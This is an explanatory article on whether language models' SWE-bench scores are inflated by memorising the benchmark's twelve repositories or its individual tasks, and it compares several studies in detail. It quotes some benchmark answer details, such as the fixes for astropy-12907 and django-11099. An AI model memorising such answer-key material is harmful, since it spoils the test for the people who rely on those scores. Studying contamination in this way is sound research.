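# Repository-level memorisation in language models: what performance drops on outside repositories say about coding benchmarks

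## Coding benchmarks built from public repositories

A repository is the full code of one software project with its history, usually kept on GitHub, the site where most open-source developers publish and discuss their work. Repository-level memorisation is a language model's memory of one project's files, the names in them and stretches of its code. A model can use this memory on any task in that project, including tasks it has not seen before. The best-known coding benchmarks take their tasks from a few public projects, which also supply training text for the models.

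SWE-bench is the most prominent of these tests. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built it from real bugs in real projects because they wanted a test closer to programmers' daily work than the short, self-contained exercises then in use.

### How a task is made

Every task starts from a code change that developers have already made. A user reports a bug or requests a feature in what GitHub calls an issue. A developer proposes a code change, called a pull request, and the project's maintainers accept it. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests and kept the accepted ones that resolved an issue and also changed the project's test files. From each they took the issue text, the code just before the change, the developers' change itself (the reference patch) and the accompanying tests. They then ran the tests before and after applying the reference patch, and kept the 2,294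 tasks in which at least one test went from failing to passing.

The model gets the issue and the code as it was before the developers fixed it. It has to find the file or function that needs changing (localisation) and write a patch. The benchmark then runs tests that the model has not seen. Some of these failed before the developers' fix, while others already passed and must still pass. If every test passes, the model has resolved the task, and its resolve rate is the share of tasks it resolves. Localisation is a large part of the work because the average task has a codebase of about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines, while the median reference patch changes around 15 lines.

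A small example is the task astropy-12907, which concerns a bug in Astropy, a library astronomers use to build complicated mathematical models out of simple ones. One of its functions returns a matrix of ones and zeros showing which inputs of a combined model affect which outputs. According to the issue, the matrix is wrong when one combined model sits inside another. The fault is in `_cstack`, a function in `astropy/modeling/separable.py` that joins the matrices of two models into a larger one. In a debugging trace from *Empowering Autonomous Debugging Agents with Efficient Dynamic Analysis* (2026), the right-hand matrix arrives with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, meaning that each output depends only on its own input. The code then fills the whole block with ones, so every output appears to depend on every input.

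The fix replaces `1` with `right`, the name of the matrix, at line 245. An agent makes exactly this edit in a transcript from *SWE-DIVE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents (models with tools for searching, editing and running code) work for simulated users. Two tests fail before the developers' fix and pass after it. Human reviewers estimated that the job takes between fifteen minutes and an hour, most of it presumably spent finding the line.

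A patch can pass a task's tests without fixing the bug. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stricter tests for about half the tasks in the 500-task version of the benchmark and re-ran patches from the thirty leading agents. About a fifth of the patches that had passed before now failed, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

### The Verified subset

Tests can also be too strict. In one SWE-bench task, from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the issue describes a function that ignores one of its settings. The hidden test requires a warning with the exact wording that the developers settled on while discussing their pull request. Nobody could work out that wording from the issue, so a model that passes has very probably seen the fix.

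OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an attempt, with SWE-bench's builders, to remove such cases. Ninety-three software developers reviewed 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers reviewed each task, and a serious objection from any one of them was enough to discard it, which removed 68.3% of the tasks. The 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified come from the remainder, and they were the standard benchmark for coding models for the next year and a half. GPT-4o, OpenAI's model of May 2024, resolved 33.2% of them. By February 2026 the best score was 80.9%, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). In it, the company announced that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark, partly because models had seen its tasks in training.

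The reviewers of SWE-bench Verified checked whether each issue was clear and its tests were fair. They did not check whether the tasks were in models' training data, and OpenAI warned at the launch that they probably were for models trained on internet text. All 500 tasks come from the same twelve repositories as the 2,294 tasks in the original SWE-bench.

### Twelve repositories, unevenly used

Jimenez and colleagues began with the hundred most downloaded packages on PyPI, the public index of Python software, as of August 2023. They wanted popular projects because these tend to be better maintained, with clearer rules for contributors and more thorough tests. They settled on twelve projects, all written in Python.

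| Repository | What it is | Lines of code | Tasks in SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Django | Framework for web applications | 407,000 | 850 |
| SymPy | Computer algebra | 678,000 | 386 |
| scikit-learn | Machine learning | 361,000 | 229 |
| Sphinx | Documentation generator | 423,000 | 187 |
| Matplotlib | Plotting | 646,000 | 184 |
| pytest | Testing framework | 111,000 | 119 |
| xarray | Labelled arrays | 137,000 | 110 |
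| Astropy | Astronomy | 804,000 | 95 |
| Pylint | Code checker | 109,000 | 57 |
| Requests | Web requests | 30,000 | 44 |
| seaborn | Statistical graphics | 105,000 | 22 |
| Flask | Framework for small web applications | 35,000 | 11 |

The shares depend more on the filters than on how widely each project is used. Flask yielded 2,434 pull requests, but only 107 of them resolved an issue and changed the tests, and 11 remained after the test runs.

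SWE-bench Verified is even more lopsided. Django supplies 231 of its 500 tasks, SymPy 75 and Flask one, so a resolve rate for Flask alone can only be 0% or 100%. Brand and Denain (2025) report in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that the five largest repositories supply more than 80% of the tasks and the five smallest about 8%. A model that resolved every Django task and failed everything else would score 46.2%, so familiarity with Django heavily affects a model's result.

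### How the code reaches a model

Companies that train models on code want it to be recent, because old code teaches outdated usage. They therefore tend to collect repositories as they stand shortly before the training cutoff, the date after which no more training data is added. These snapshots already contain the fixes that the benchmark tasks ask for. The training data can include the solution to astropy-12907 without the pull request, because any copy of `separable.py` from after the fix contains the corrected line unless someone has since rewritten it.

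Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, measured how common this is for six bug-fixing benchmarks. More than 85% of the source repositories appear in The Stack v2, the largest public collection of code for training models, and more than half of the reference patches persist in later versions of the code. Some of the other patches probably entered training sets too, through snapshots taken before later rewrites removed them. The leading closed models are harder to check because their makers do not publish their training data, but that data very likely includes Django.

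The dates of SWE-bench's tasks do not rule out memorisation. In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) found that more than 94% of the benchmark's issues were older than the training cutoffs of the models they examined, the newest of which was GPT-4o. The latest task in SWE-bench Verified dates from August 2023, so a model released in 2026 could have trained on every task in Verified.

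Snapshots are one of several ways a repository's contents can enter training data. GitHub users make forks, which are full copies of a repository under another account, and programmers paste files from well-known libraries into their own projects. Manuals, release notes, tutorials and forum answers repeat the names of functions and explain what they do. Brand and Denain point out that open datasets also include issues and pull requests. Builders of training sets usually delete duplicate files, but they can miss a fork that now differs from the original or a tutorial that quotes ten lines.

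This repetition makes memorisation more likely. Each time a model trains on a passage, the training process adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly, so that each word or symbol becomes more probable given the text before it. A single encounter has a small effect, which training on later text may undo. When the same passage recurs many times, the adjustments accumulate, and eventually the model can reproduce the rest of the passage exactly from its first few words. Wu and colleagues cite several earlier studies that found models more likely to memorise repeated data, and their own test for whether a repository was in the training set relies on this tendency.

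SWE-bench uses projects chosen for their popularity, which models were therefore likely to know well. But popularity is an indirect sign of familiarity, and sometimes a poor one. Popularity is how widely people use or copy a repository, usually measured by downloads, forks and stars (bookmarks that GitHub users give to projects they like). Familiarity is how much a particular model knows about a repository before seeing any of it in the test, and measuring it requires probing the model. For example, when thousands of automated systems reinstall a package every night, its download count rises, but the reinstalls add nothing to any model's training data.

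### What a model may know

A model that resolves astropy-12907 may remember that the fix replaces `1` with `right`. This is task-level memorisation, which some researchers call instance-specific memorization, and it is of little use on other Astropy tasks. Another model may not remember this bug but still know that Astropy keeps its separability code in `astropy/modeling/separable.py`, and that `_cstack` joins matrices there. This is repository-level memorisation, also called repository-bias memorization. It shortens the search here and may do the same on other Astropy tasks. A model also learns general facts from its training data, such as that assigning 1 to a block of an array in Python fills every cell of the block. A programmer who had never opened Astropy would know this too. Such knowledge applies in any Python project, including a private one, and is part of the general skill that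 a coding benchmark is meant to measure.

The two levels of memory can overlap. A model that could recite the current version of `separable.py` would also recite the fix, even if it had never seen the issue. Contamination, which means that test tasks or their solutions are present in the training data, differs from memory because a model can train on a file and retain almost nothing of it. A model can also remember a project without contamination. For example, training on a 2021 snapshot of Astropy would make a model familiar with the project but would not give it the solution to a bug that developers fixed in 2022.

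Memorisation also differs from looking up an answer during the test, as an agent does when it finds the later fix on the web or in the repository's stored history. Some tasks require neither, because the issue or its comments already gave the solution. Aleithan and colleagues found this for 82 of 251 successful patches from an agent running GPT-4, and they treat it as a leak. Brand and Denain disagree because real bug reports often suggest a fix. Their view seems better if the benchmark is meant to resemble ordinary work.

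Jimenez and colleagues trained a model of their own on tasks similar to SWE-bench's, taken from 37 other repositories so that none of the benchmark's twelve would appear in that material. They also compared benchmark tasks from before 2023 with later ones. Claude 2, the strongest model they tested, resolved 4.87% of the older tasks and 4.23% of the newer ones when given the files that needed editing. They found this promising, as a sign that models were not simply reproducing newer versions of the code. The comparison is weaker evidence than it appears, because the old and new tasks come from the same twelve repositories. Familiarity with one of them, such as Django, would help with both and leave no gap. Supplying the right files also removes the need to search for them, which is where knowing a repository ought to help most.

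Measuring the effect of repository-level memory requires testing models on outside repositories, meaning those from which the benchmark draws no tasks. Researchers have found that scores drop on these repositories, even when the projects are just as popular. But scores also differ widely among the benchmark's own twelve repositories, so a drop on an outside repository may not be due to memory. In the same 2023 experiments, Claude 2 resolved 15.9% of the tasks from Requests and 1.9% of those from SymPy, and the other models showed a broadly similar pattern across repositories. The Requests figure is based on only seven successes in 44 tasks. Requests is also much smaller than SymPy, with 30,000 lines against 678,000, which may explain some of the difference.

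## The view that models have memorised the benchmark's repositories

*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Moghaddam, 2025) argues that scores drop on outside repositories because models have memorised the benchmark's own. The paper appeared in June 2025, and a December revision added a third experiment and more outside repositories. It tested ten models released between May 2024 and May 2025, six from OpenAI and four from Anthropic. Much stronger models have since replaced all ten, so the percentages are out of date, but the reasoning would apply to any model trained on public code.

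Liang and colleagues worry that models know some repositories much better than others, and that SWE-bench may draw its tasks from the ones models know best. They call this unequal familiarity repository-bias memorization. They do not object to a model knowing a repository, which is useful in ordinary work. But a developer with ten years' experience of Django would do well on a test full of Django bugs, and the result would be a poor guide to how that developer would cope with an unfamiliar project. Liang and colleagues also think that models remember individual SWE-bench tasks, and they designed their experiments to detect both kinds of memorization.

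OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so Liang and colleagues could not search it for the repositories. Instead, they adapted a method from software testing. When engineers do not know a program's correct output, they can compare several similar programs and investigate where the results differ. Liang and colleagues gave the same models several similar sets of tasks. They reasoned that general coding skill should produce roughly equal scores on all the sets, while memory should raise scores on the sets that overlap most with the training data.

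### The six sets of tasks

These are the sets as they stand in the December revision:

| Task set | Tasks | Source |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | The twelve benchmark repositories |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 200 | A random sample of the full SWE-bench, excluding Verified |
| Newer issues | 217 | Benchmark repositories, after the collection of SWE-bench |
| Outside repositories | 245 | Seven popular projects, among them NumPy, pandas and PyTorch |
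| RefactorBench | 39 | Part of a benchmark of restructuring tasks in Python projects |
| SWE-bench C# | 75 | Projects written mainly in the language C# |

The outside repositories matter most for the argument. NumPy handles arrays of numbers, pandas handles tables of data, and PyTorch is one of the main tools for building neural networks. The June version used only pandas and PyTorch, which the researchers described as "almost certainly well-represented in training data". Both have been public for years and have extensive documentation and many users. If models were just good at popular Python projects, they should do as well on pandas as on Django.

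The newer issues help distinguish memorisation of individual SWE-bench tasks from memorisation of the projects themselves. A model that has memorised only the tasks should lose its advantage on later issues from the same projects, whereas a model that has memorised the projects should keep most of it. Jimenez and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that their collection procedure could keep producing tasks newer than any model's training data. The newer issues used here are later than SWE-bench, but some may be older than the training cutoffs of the most recent models in the experiment.

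RefactorBench and the C# tasks are less useful for comparison. *RefactorBench* (2025) consists of 100 handwritten tasks that require a model to reorganise code across several files. The instructions in the 39 tasks used here average about 15 tokens (words, parts of words or symbols), against 451 for an issue in Verified. The repositories are also larger. Liang and colleagues accept that this makes the tasks harder. The C# tasks are more like Verified, with about 717 source files per repository against 764, and issues averaging 586 tokens. But they are in a different programming language, and a model may be weaker in C# regardless of what it has memorised.

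### Naming the faulty file

The first experiment tests whether a model can find a bug without seeing the repository. The prompt contains the repository's name and the text of the issue, with no list of files and no code except what the issue quotes. The model discusses the problem and then gives a single file path. The answer is correct only if it exactly matches the path of a file the developers changed, so the right filename in the wrong folder is marked wrong.

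In one of the paper's examples, a scikit-learn user reports that the class `RidgeClassifierCV` rejects the setting `store_cv_values`. The right answer is `sklearn/linear_model/ridge.py`. A model might remember this file from training, or it might work out the path from the user's sample code, which imports `linear_model` from `sklearn`, and the class name, which begins with "Ridge".

The average Verified task has about 764 Python files to choose from, so a blind guess would be right well under 1% of the time. The ten models were right in 60% to 76% of the tasks, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored highest. Liang and colleagues state a best score of 53% for the outside repositories, although the chart in their December revision shows 56%.

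Some correct answers require no memory, because the issue already contains the path. A bug report often includes Python's error message, which lists the files the program was running when it failed. In 135 of the 500 Verified tasks (27%), the issue mentions a file that the developers changed, and the models got 83% to 93% of these right. In the June version, only 16.5% of the tasks from outside repositories had such a mention, so the raw comparison favours Verified.

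To correct for this, the researchers also calculated filtered accuracy, which leaves out issues containing file paths or import statements. On Verified, filtering lowers o3's score from 76% to 71%, and that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the weakest of the ten models, from 60% to 51%. The June version gives both measures for every model on every set. That version had fewer than 160 outside tasks, all from pandas and PyTorch, and 344 newer issues, all from Django, SymPy and scikit-learn. The table shows the lowest and highest scores among the ten models.

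| Task set (June 2025 version) | All issues | Filtered accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 60–76% | 51–71% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 57–71% | 50–65% |
| Newer issues, benchmark repositories | 43–59% | 31–50% |
| Outside repositories | 38–53% | 31–46% |
| RefactorBench | 17–51% | 15–50% |
| SWE-bench C# | 20–36% | 6–25% |

All ten models did worse on the outside repositories than on Verified, by roughly 15 to 27 percentage points on all issues and 11 to 29 after filtering. This is the paper's strongest result because it rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that models were copying paths from the issues. The gap also appears in models from two companies that train separately, so an oddity in one company's training data is an unlikely cause. Liang and colleagues conclude that the cause is a systematic pattern in what models train on. However, all ten models would also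 do worse on the outside repositories if those tasks were simply harder.

The newer issues fit the argument less well. After filtering, the models did little better on them than on the outside repositories, though the two sets also differ in age. The largest drop the researchers report, 47 points, is between Verified and the C# tasks, which differ in programming language as well as repository.

Models' scores on outside repositories are low only compared with their scores on the benchmark's repositories. A model that names the right file in half of its attempts, without seeing a list of files, clearly knows something about pandas and PyTorch or can infer a good deal from their issues. The dispute is therefore about why models do even better on the benchmark's repositories.

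### Rewriting deleted functions

A correct path shows at most that a model has learned how a project's files are arranged. The second experiment tests whether the model can produce the code itself. Liang and colleagues selected tasks in which the developers' fix lies inside functions, and deleted those functions from the pre-fix version of the file. The model receives the issue, the rest of the file and the names of the deleted functions. It must write each function in full without seeing its parameters, its documentation or any other file in the project.

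The score is the share of five-token sequences in the model's function that also appear in the developers' fixed version. A line of ten tokens, for example, contains six such sequences. If only the last token is wrong, five of the six still match, but if only the fifth is wrong, just one does. Long unbroken stretches of identical text therefore score much higher than scattered similarities.

The calculation also prevents a model from gaining by repetition. Suppose a sequence *s* occurs *p(s)* times in the model's function and *r(s)* times in the developers'. The score is then

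overlap = Σ min(*p(s)*, *r(s)*) / Σ *p(s)*,

where both sums run over all the sequences in the model's function. A sequence that the model writes three times and the developers wrote once counts as one match out of three.

The highest overlap was 34.9% on Verified and 28.7% on the other SWE-bench tasks. On the remaining four sets it never exceeded 18.2%. These are averages, so they do not show whether a model reproduced some functions in full and made up the rest, or got part of each one right.

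Some overlap would occur even if the model had memorised nothing, because the issue describes what the function should do, and the rest of the file shows how the project names things and often how other code calls the missing function. Liang and colleagues call this kind of measure noisy for complex patches, because any correct solution shares much of its text with the developers' own. They therefore rely on the difference in overlap between sets of tasks. If the issue and the surrounding file help equally in every set, the additional overlap on SWE-bench tasks comes from the model having seen the code.

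The 18.2% figure comes from the newer issues in the benchmark's own repositories. In the June version, the best overlap on these issues (18.3%) was about the same as on the outside repositories (17.7%). Liang and colleagues infer that the models had memorised particular SWE-bench solutions and were not generally familiar with the surrounding code. Their reading of this experiment therefore supports task-level memorisation more than repository-level memorisation.

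Another comparison in the June version gives the repository-level view better support. The researchers also measured the overlap between the model's function and the old, faulty one they had deleted. A model could have seen that old code in any ordinary copy of the project, even if it had never seen the fix. On the newer issues, 20.3% of the sequences written by Claude 4 Opus matched the old code, a higher share than matched the fixed version. On the outside repositories, 13.9% matched the old code. Seven of the eight models showed a difference in the same direction, although for GPT-4.1 it was less than one percentage point, and o3-mini showed none.

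One would expect this result if the models had memorised Django's existing code better than that of pandas. But the researchers took their outside tasks from the earliest issues of pandas and PyTorch, and the old code in those tasks may have been removed from the projects long before anyone collected them for training. If so, a low overlap would be weak evidence of how well the models have memorised the projects' current code.

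Overlap also varies more between models than the file-naming scores do. Among Anthropic's models, overlap on Verified rose with each release, from 15.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 35.0% for Claude 4 Opus. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had 8.4% overlap, less than both older GPT-4o versions. GPT-4.1 and o3-mini both had higher overlap on the C# tasks than on Verified.

o3-mini named the right file in 69% of Verified tasks, but its rewritten functions overlapped with the developers' by only 3.6%. It may have memorised where things were but not the code, or it may have memorised the code and still written the functions in its own style. A good score for naming files therefore does not imply that a model can reproduce their contents.

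### Continuing the code before a fix

The December revision adds an experiment in which the model gets the lines of code just before the developers' fix and has to continue from there. Like the function experiment, it covered eight of the ten models. Depending on the model, the continuation matched the developers' code exactly in 11.7% to 31.6% of Verified tasks.

An exact match is strong evidence of memorisation when the fix is long or contains arbitrary choices, such as the wording of an error message, but much weaker evidence when the fix is short. For example, the developers fixed astropy-12907 by replacing `1` with the name of a matrix, and a competent programmer might well write the same thing without having seen their fix.

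Liang and colleagues ran this experiment only on Verified, so there is no score from outside repositories to show how many exact matches skill alone would produce. The results suggest that models can reproduce some of the benchmark's fixes, but they don't show whether models continue Django's code more accurately than NumPy's.

### Similar tests on later models

More recent models can also name files in repositories they have not been shown. In *GraphScent*, Naagarajan (2026) tested three sizes of Gemma 4, a family of Google models that anyone can download. The models were given only the repository's name and the issue, and could suggest up to five files. One group of issues came from four well-known projects: FastAPI, Rich, Requests and HTTPX. The other group came from 84 other Python projects and dated from 2025 and 2026.

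When an issue did not name the file, the largest model's guesses included a correct file 38.7% of the time for the well-known projects and 11.1% for the others. For the smallest model, the rates were 8.4% and 3.2%. Larger models generally retain more of their training data, so a gap that widens with model size is consistent with memorisation. But the other projects' issues are more recent, and some may describe files that did not exist when the models were trained.

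Of the four well-known projects, only Requests is among SWE-bench's twelve, so the Gemma results suggest that models have memorised well-known repositories better than obscure ones. The experiment has little bearing on Liang and colleagues' more surprising claim that models have memorised the benchmark's repositories better than equally well-known ones.

*CodeSpecBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models write precise descriptions of what code should do, used a stricter version of the test. It gave GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, the repository's name and the issue for tasks in Verified. It flagged a task only if the model named both a correct file and a function or class that the developers changed, and if none of the relevant names appeared in the issue, even in part. Thirty-four tasks met these conditions. The count can't be compared with o3's 71%, because many issues mention at least one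 such name, so their tasks could not qualify however much the model had memorised.

Even under these conditions, *CodeSpecBench* allows three explanations of a correct answer. The model may have seen the issue or its fix, it may know the project's conventions, or it may have inferred the location from the issue. Only knowing the project's conventions is repository-level memorisation.

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) describes a test in which human experts divided each Verified issue into parts and revealed them to the model one at a time, from general to specific. The model also saw the task's identifier, but not the repository, the fix or the tests. After each step, the experts checked whether the model's answer contained task details they had not yet revealed. For every model, they found clear evidence of this in more than 65% of the tasks. But an identifier such as astropy-12907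 contains the number of the developers' pull request, so it may prompt a model to recall that task. The test is therefore better evidence of whether models have seen SWE-bench than of how well they know Astropy.

### From the gap to memory of the repositories

The argument that Liang and colleagues draw from the gap between Verified and the outside repositories has three premises and a conclusion:

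1. During training, models have had about as much exposure to the popular outside repositories as to the benchmark's repositories.
2. Tasks from the two groups of repositories are about equally difficult.
3. Models nevertheless score lower on the outside repositories.
4. Models therefore have knowledge specific to the benchmark's repositories, which raises their scores there and does not carry over to other projects.

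If the premises are true, neither general coding skill nor general familiarity with popular Python projects can explain the difference, because either would help equally with both groups. Liang and colleagues make the strong claim that models have overfitted to the dozen repositories in SWE-bench, meaning they have learned the peculiarities of those projects instead of skills that would work elsewhere.

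The researchers measured the lower score but assumed equal exposure and equal difficulty. Their support for equal exposure is the popularity of the outside projects, which is only an indirect sign of it. They did not measure how often each project occurs in any model's training data.

Equal exposure is also hard to reconcile with the researchers' explanation. They define repository-bias memorization as unequal familiarity caused by imbalances in the training data. If models had equal exposure to both groups, there would be no such imbalance, and it would be unclear why they would remember Django better than pandas.

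One possible explanation is that models have had equal ordinary exposure to the benchmark's repositories and the outside ones, and that the benchmark has added to their exposure to its own. SWE-bench became the standard test for coding models, so companies had a reason to train on similar tasks, and people discussed its tasks and posted solutions online. This would give models extra practice with the twelve repositories that stars and downloads would not reflect. Liang and colleagues suggest something similar, that developers may have optimised models for the benchmark. If so, a high score on SWE-bench partly reflects the attention the benchmark has attracted.

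The other possibility is that ordinary training data already contained more material from the benchmark's repositories than from outside ones. Models would then still be more familiar with the benchmark's repositories, as the conclusion requires, but the cause would be those projects' prominence in public code rather than SWE-bench. Scores would still overestimate how well models do on less familiar projects. But comparing benchmark repositories with outside ones would be the wrong test, since performance should not drop on an outside project that appeared in the training data roughly as often as Django.

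Difficulty depends on the experiment, so it is hard to establish that the sets are equally difficult. Naming files is easy when a project's filenames resemble the words users put in bug reports, as `ridge.py` does, while rewriting functions is easy when the functions are short and conventional. The June version compares the number of files and the length of the issues for Verified, RefactorBench and the C# tasks, but gives neither figure for pandas and PyTorch, the two projects the argument then relied on. The sets also differ in the age of their tasks and in how the researchers selected them.

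The claim that memory inflates SWE-bench scores also depends on the premise that the knowledge revealed by the three experiments still helps a model once the code is available. The experiments don't establish this, since none of them required a model to resolve a task. In the benchmark itself, an agent can list the files, search them for a word from the issue and read the functions it finds. Already knowing where to look saves a model some of this work, but a model without that knowledge may still find the right code.

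Wu and colleagues found that a model that has memorised a patch can still fail if it misjudges where the bug is, because it then applies the patch in the wrong place. Knowing the project's layout could prevent that mistake, and could also help with bugs whose fixes the model has never seen. Measuring how much it helps requires testing models that can read the repository. Renaming the project's files and functions is another check, since it makes a model's memory of them less useful.

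*SWE-QA* (2025) compares repositories under conditions closer to ordinary work, asking questions about how a project's code behaves and letting an agent explore the code before answering. Answers averaged 68.59 points on SWE-bench's repositories and 64.98 on three others. The paper tentatively attributes the 3.61-point gap to less leakage from the newer projects. The gap is in the direction the repository-level view predicts, but it is small next to the variation within SWE-bench, where averages ranged from 62.01 for Pylint to 75.42 for Flask. The lowest-scoring outside project that the paper mentions, the package manager Conan, scored 64.51, which is higher than Pylint.

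## The view that models remember individual tasks

Models might do better on SWE-bench's repositories because they have memorised the benchmark's tasks and solutions rather than the projects themselves. That problem would be easier to fix, because the benchmark's builders could keep the twelve repositories and replace only the tasks.

In *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025) argue that the tasks themselves have leaked. They cite Zhou and colleagues, who searched the training data of StarCoder, an open code model, and found a leakage rate of 10.6% for SWE-bench Verified. StarCoder's training data included GitHub issues as well as code.

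### Naming files with and without a list

No such search is possible for closed models, so Prathifkumar and colleagues tested two of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025). The task, as in the file-naming experiment of Liang and colleagues, was to name the files that the fix would change. One version of the test provided only the issue, and the other added a list of every file path in the repository, but none of the code. An answer could include several files, with no penalty for wrong ones.

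The researchers compared Verified with two other sources of tasks. BeetleBox is a large collection of bug reports in several programming languages. From it they drew five Python projects at random and took 100 issues from each:

- Ansible, which configures servers
- Apache Airflow, which schedules data-processing jobs
- PostHog, which tracks how people use a product
- LocalStack, which imitates Amazon's cloud services on a developer's own machine
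- LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models

One of the researchers read these issues and replaced any that were too vague for a developer to act on. The other source was SWE-rebench, which keeps collecting new tasks in the style of SWE-bench. Its January and September 2025 batches came after the models' training cutoff, which the paper gives as November 2024.

The table shows the results for Claude 3.5. Those for Claude 3.7 were similar.

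| Task set | Tasks | Issue only: all files | Issue only: at least one | With file list: all files | With file list: at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 65.0% | 72.8% | 76.0% | 83.6% |
| BeetleBox | 500 | 12.2% | 43.0% | 21.0% | 68.6% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 109 | 17.4% | 34.9% | 43.1% | 87.2% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 50 | 12.0% | 34.0% | 28.0% | 74.0% |

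Given only the issue, Claude 3.5 named every changed file more than five times as often on Verified as on BeetleBox. Prathifkumar and colleagues argue that general knowledge of how popular open-source Python projects are laid out should have helped on every set, since all the sets come from such projects. They conclude that the models had probably seen the Verified tasks.

An obvious weakness of comparing 65% with 12.2% is that naming every changed file is easier when there is only one. The paper does not report how many files each fix changes, but its results give a minimum for the share of fixes that change more than one. If a model names one changed file and misses another, the fix must involve at least two. With the file list, Claude 3.5 did this on 47.6% of the BeetleBox tasks, so at least that share of the fixes change more than one file. The same calculation gives minimums of 44% and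 46% for the two SWE-rebench batches, but only 7.6% for Verified.

Much of the difference between BeetleBox and Verified on the stricter measure probably comes from the number of files in each fix. When Claude 3.5 found at least one changed file in a BeetleBox task from the issue alone, it found all of them 28% of the time. With the file list, the figure was 31%. On Verified, the two figures were 89% and 91%. If the model's BeetleBox answers had been incomplete because it did not know the filenames, the list should have helped much more.

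The looser measure has the opposite bias, because a fix that changes five files gives a model five chances to name one of them. Claude 3.5 still scored 72.8% on Verified and 43% on BeetleBox. This 30-point gap is better evidence than the gap on the stricter measure, because the difference in the number of files changed would tend to narrow it.

Giving the models a list of paths reduced the gap to 15 points. With the list, Claude 3.5 did slightly better on the January SWE-rebench tasks than on Verified, and Claude 3.7 did about equally well on both, although the paper describes the Verified results as always better. Fixes that change several files probably raised the January scores. But Claude 3.5's score on those tasks rose from 34.9% to 87.2% with the list, which suggests that it could usually recognise a relevant file once it saw the path. On Verified, it seems to have already known most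 of the paths or been able to infer them.

It is harder to tell how the models learned the paths. A model might place a login bug in `django/contrib/auth/backends.py` because it was trained on the task itself or because it was trained on Django in general. Prathifkumar and colleagues exclude the second possibility by assuming that models have learned Ansible and LangChain about as well as Django. Liang and colleagues needed a similar assumption about pandas and PyTorch, but Prathifkumar and colleagues' version is less plausible because LangChain dates from 2022, while Django has been public since 2005.

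The paper also keeps issues that already name the faulty file, and about a quarter of the issues in Verified do so. The September batch is so small that a single task changes the score by two points.

The experiment also did not include newer issues from the benchmark's own repositories, which would help to distinguish memory of individual tasks from memory of repositories. Liang and colleagues' filtered results on such issues favour the view that models had memorised tasks.

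### Getting models to recite the fixes

In its February 2026 analysis, OpenAI looked for more direct evidence by trying to make models recite the tasks. It tested GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. It left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

GPT-5 questioned the model being tested about each task in Verified. It received the task's identifier, description, reference patch and tests, and had 15 turns to draw out details. It could change its questions and instructions as it went along, and could write the opening words of an answer for the tested model to continue. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task the answer contained. Another judge checked the strongest cases to see whether GPT-5 had given the solution away in its questions. OpenAI then reviewed its published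 examples by hand.

All three models reproduced a fix or exact details of a task in at least some cases. The clearest published example is from Gemini 3 Flash. The prompt identified the task only as django-11099, yet the model described the bug, which let usernames end in a line break. It also wrote the fix, replacing `$` with `\Z` in the right two places, and gave the correct line numbers. General knowledge of Django would not connect that number with that bug.

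In OpenAI's GPT-5.2 example, the prompt contained the identifier django-11451 and part of the issue's title, about avoiding a database query when the username is missing. GPT-5.2 named the right file, class and function, and wrote the developers' new condition, `if username is None or password is None`. But it put the condition in the wrong place, so its output was not the exact reference patch that OpenAI describes.

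Some Django sites identify users by an email address or another field instead of a username. The function therefore looks up that field when it has no username, and the developers' condition comes after this lookup. GPT-5.2 put the condition before the lookup, so its version would reject valid logins on those sites. Wu and colleagues found the same kind of failure in models that had memorised a patch.

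Claude Opus 4.5 quoted several lines of Astropy code and the comment above them when given a prompt that described the change in astropy-13236. OpenAI presents these lines as the change the developers introduced, but the reference patch deletes them. They were part of Astropy's code before the fix, so a model could have learned them from any copy of the project made at that time. The example is therefore at least as good evidence of repository-level memorisation as of task-level memorisation.

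The same is true of the case OpenAI uses to explain how it first noticed the problem. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks the company considered almost impossible. One of them, django-14725, has tests that require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a statement that Django added such a parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2. That information is in Django's release notes, so a programmer who follows Django could know it without having heard of SWE-bench.

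OpenAI concluded that all the models it tested had trained on some of the problems and solutions in SWE-bench Verified. It argued that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark, and it stopped reporting Verified scores. It recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder benchmark, instead. OpenAI found fewer and milder cases of exposure when it questioned models about Pro in the same way, and no model recited a complete reference patch.

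The Gemini example is hard to explain without memory of the task, so at least some recall of this kind occurs. But OpenAI does not say how many of the 500 tasks the questioning succeeded on, so readers cannot estimate the effect on any model's score. The questioning also gave the models far more prompting than a coding agent receives, and a model that can recite a fix after 15 turns of targeted questions may not recall it while working on the bug.

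### Faulty tests

Besides its concerns about training data, OpenAI dropped Verified because some of the tasks were faulty. Its reasoning model o3 did not consistently solve 138 of the 500 tasks over 64 runs, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each of these. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of them, which is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark.

The most common fault, in 35.5% of the reviewed tasks, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the fix. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that was not in the description. In pylint-4551, for example, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. That name does not appear in the issue, so a working fix fails if the function has a different name.

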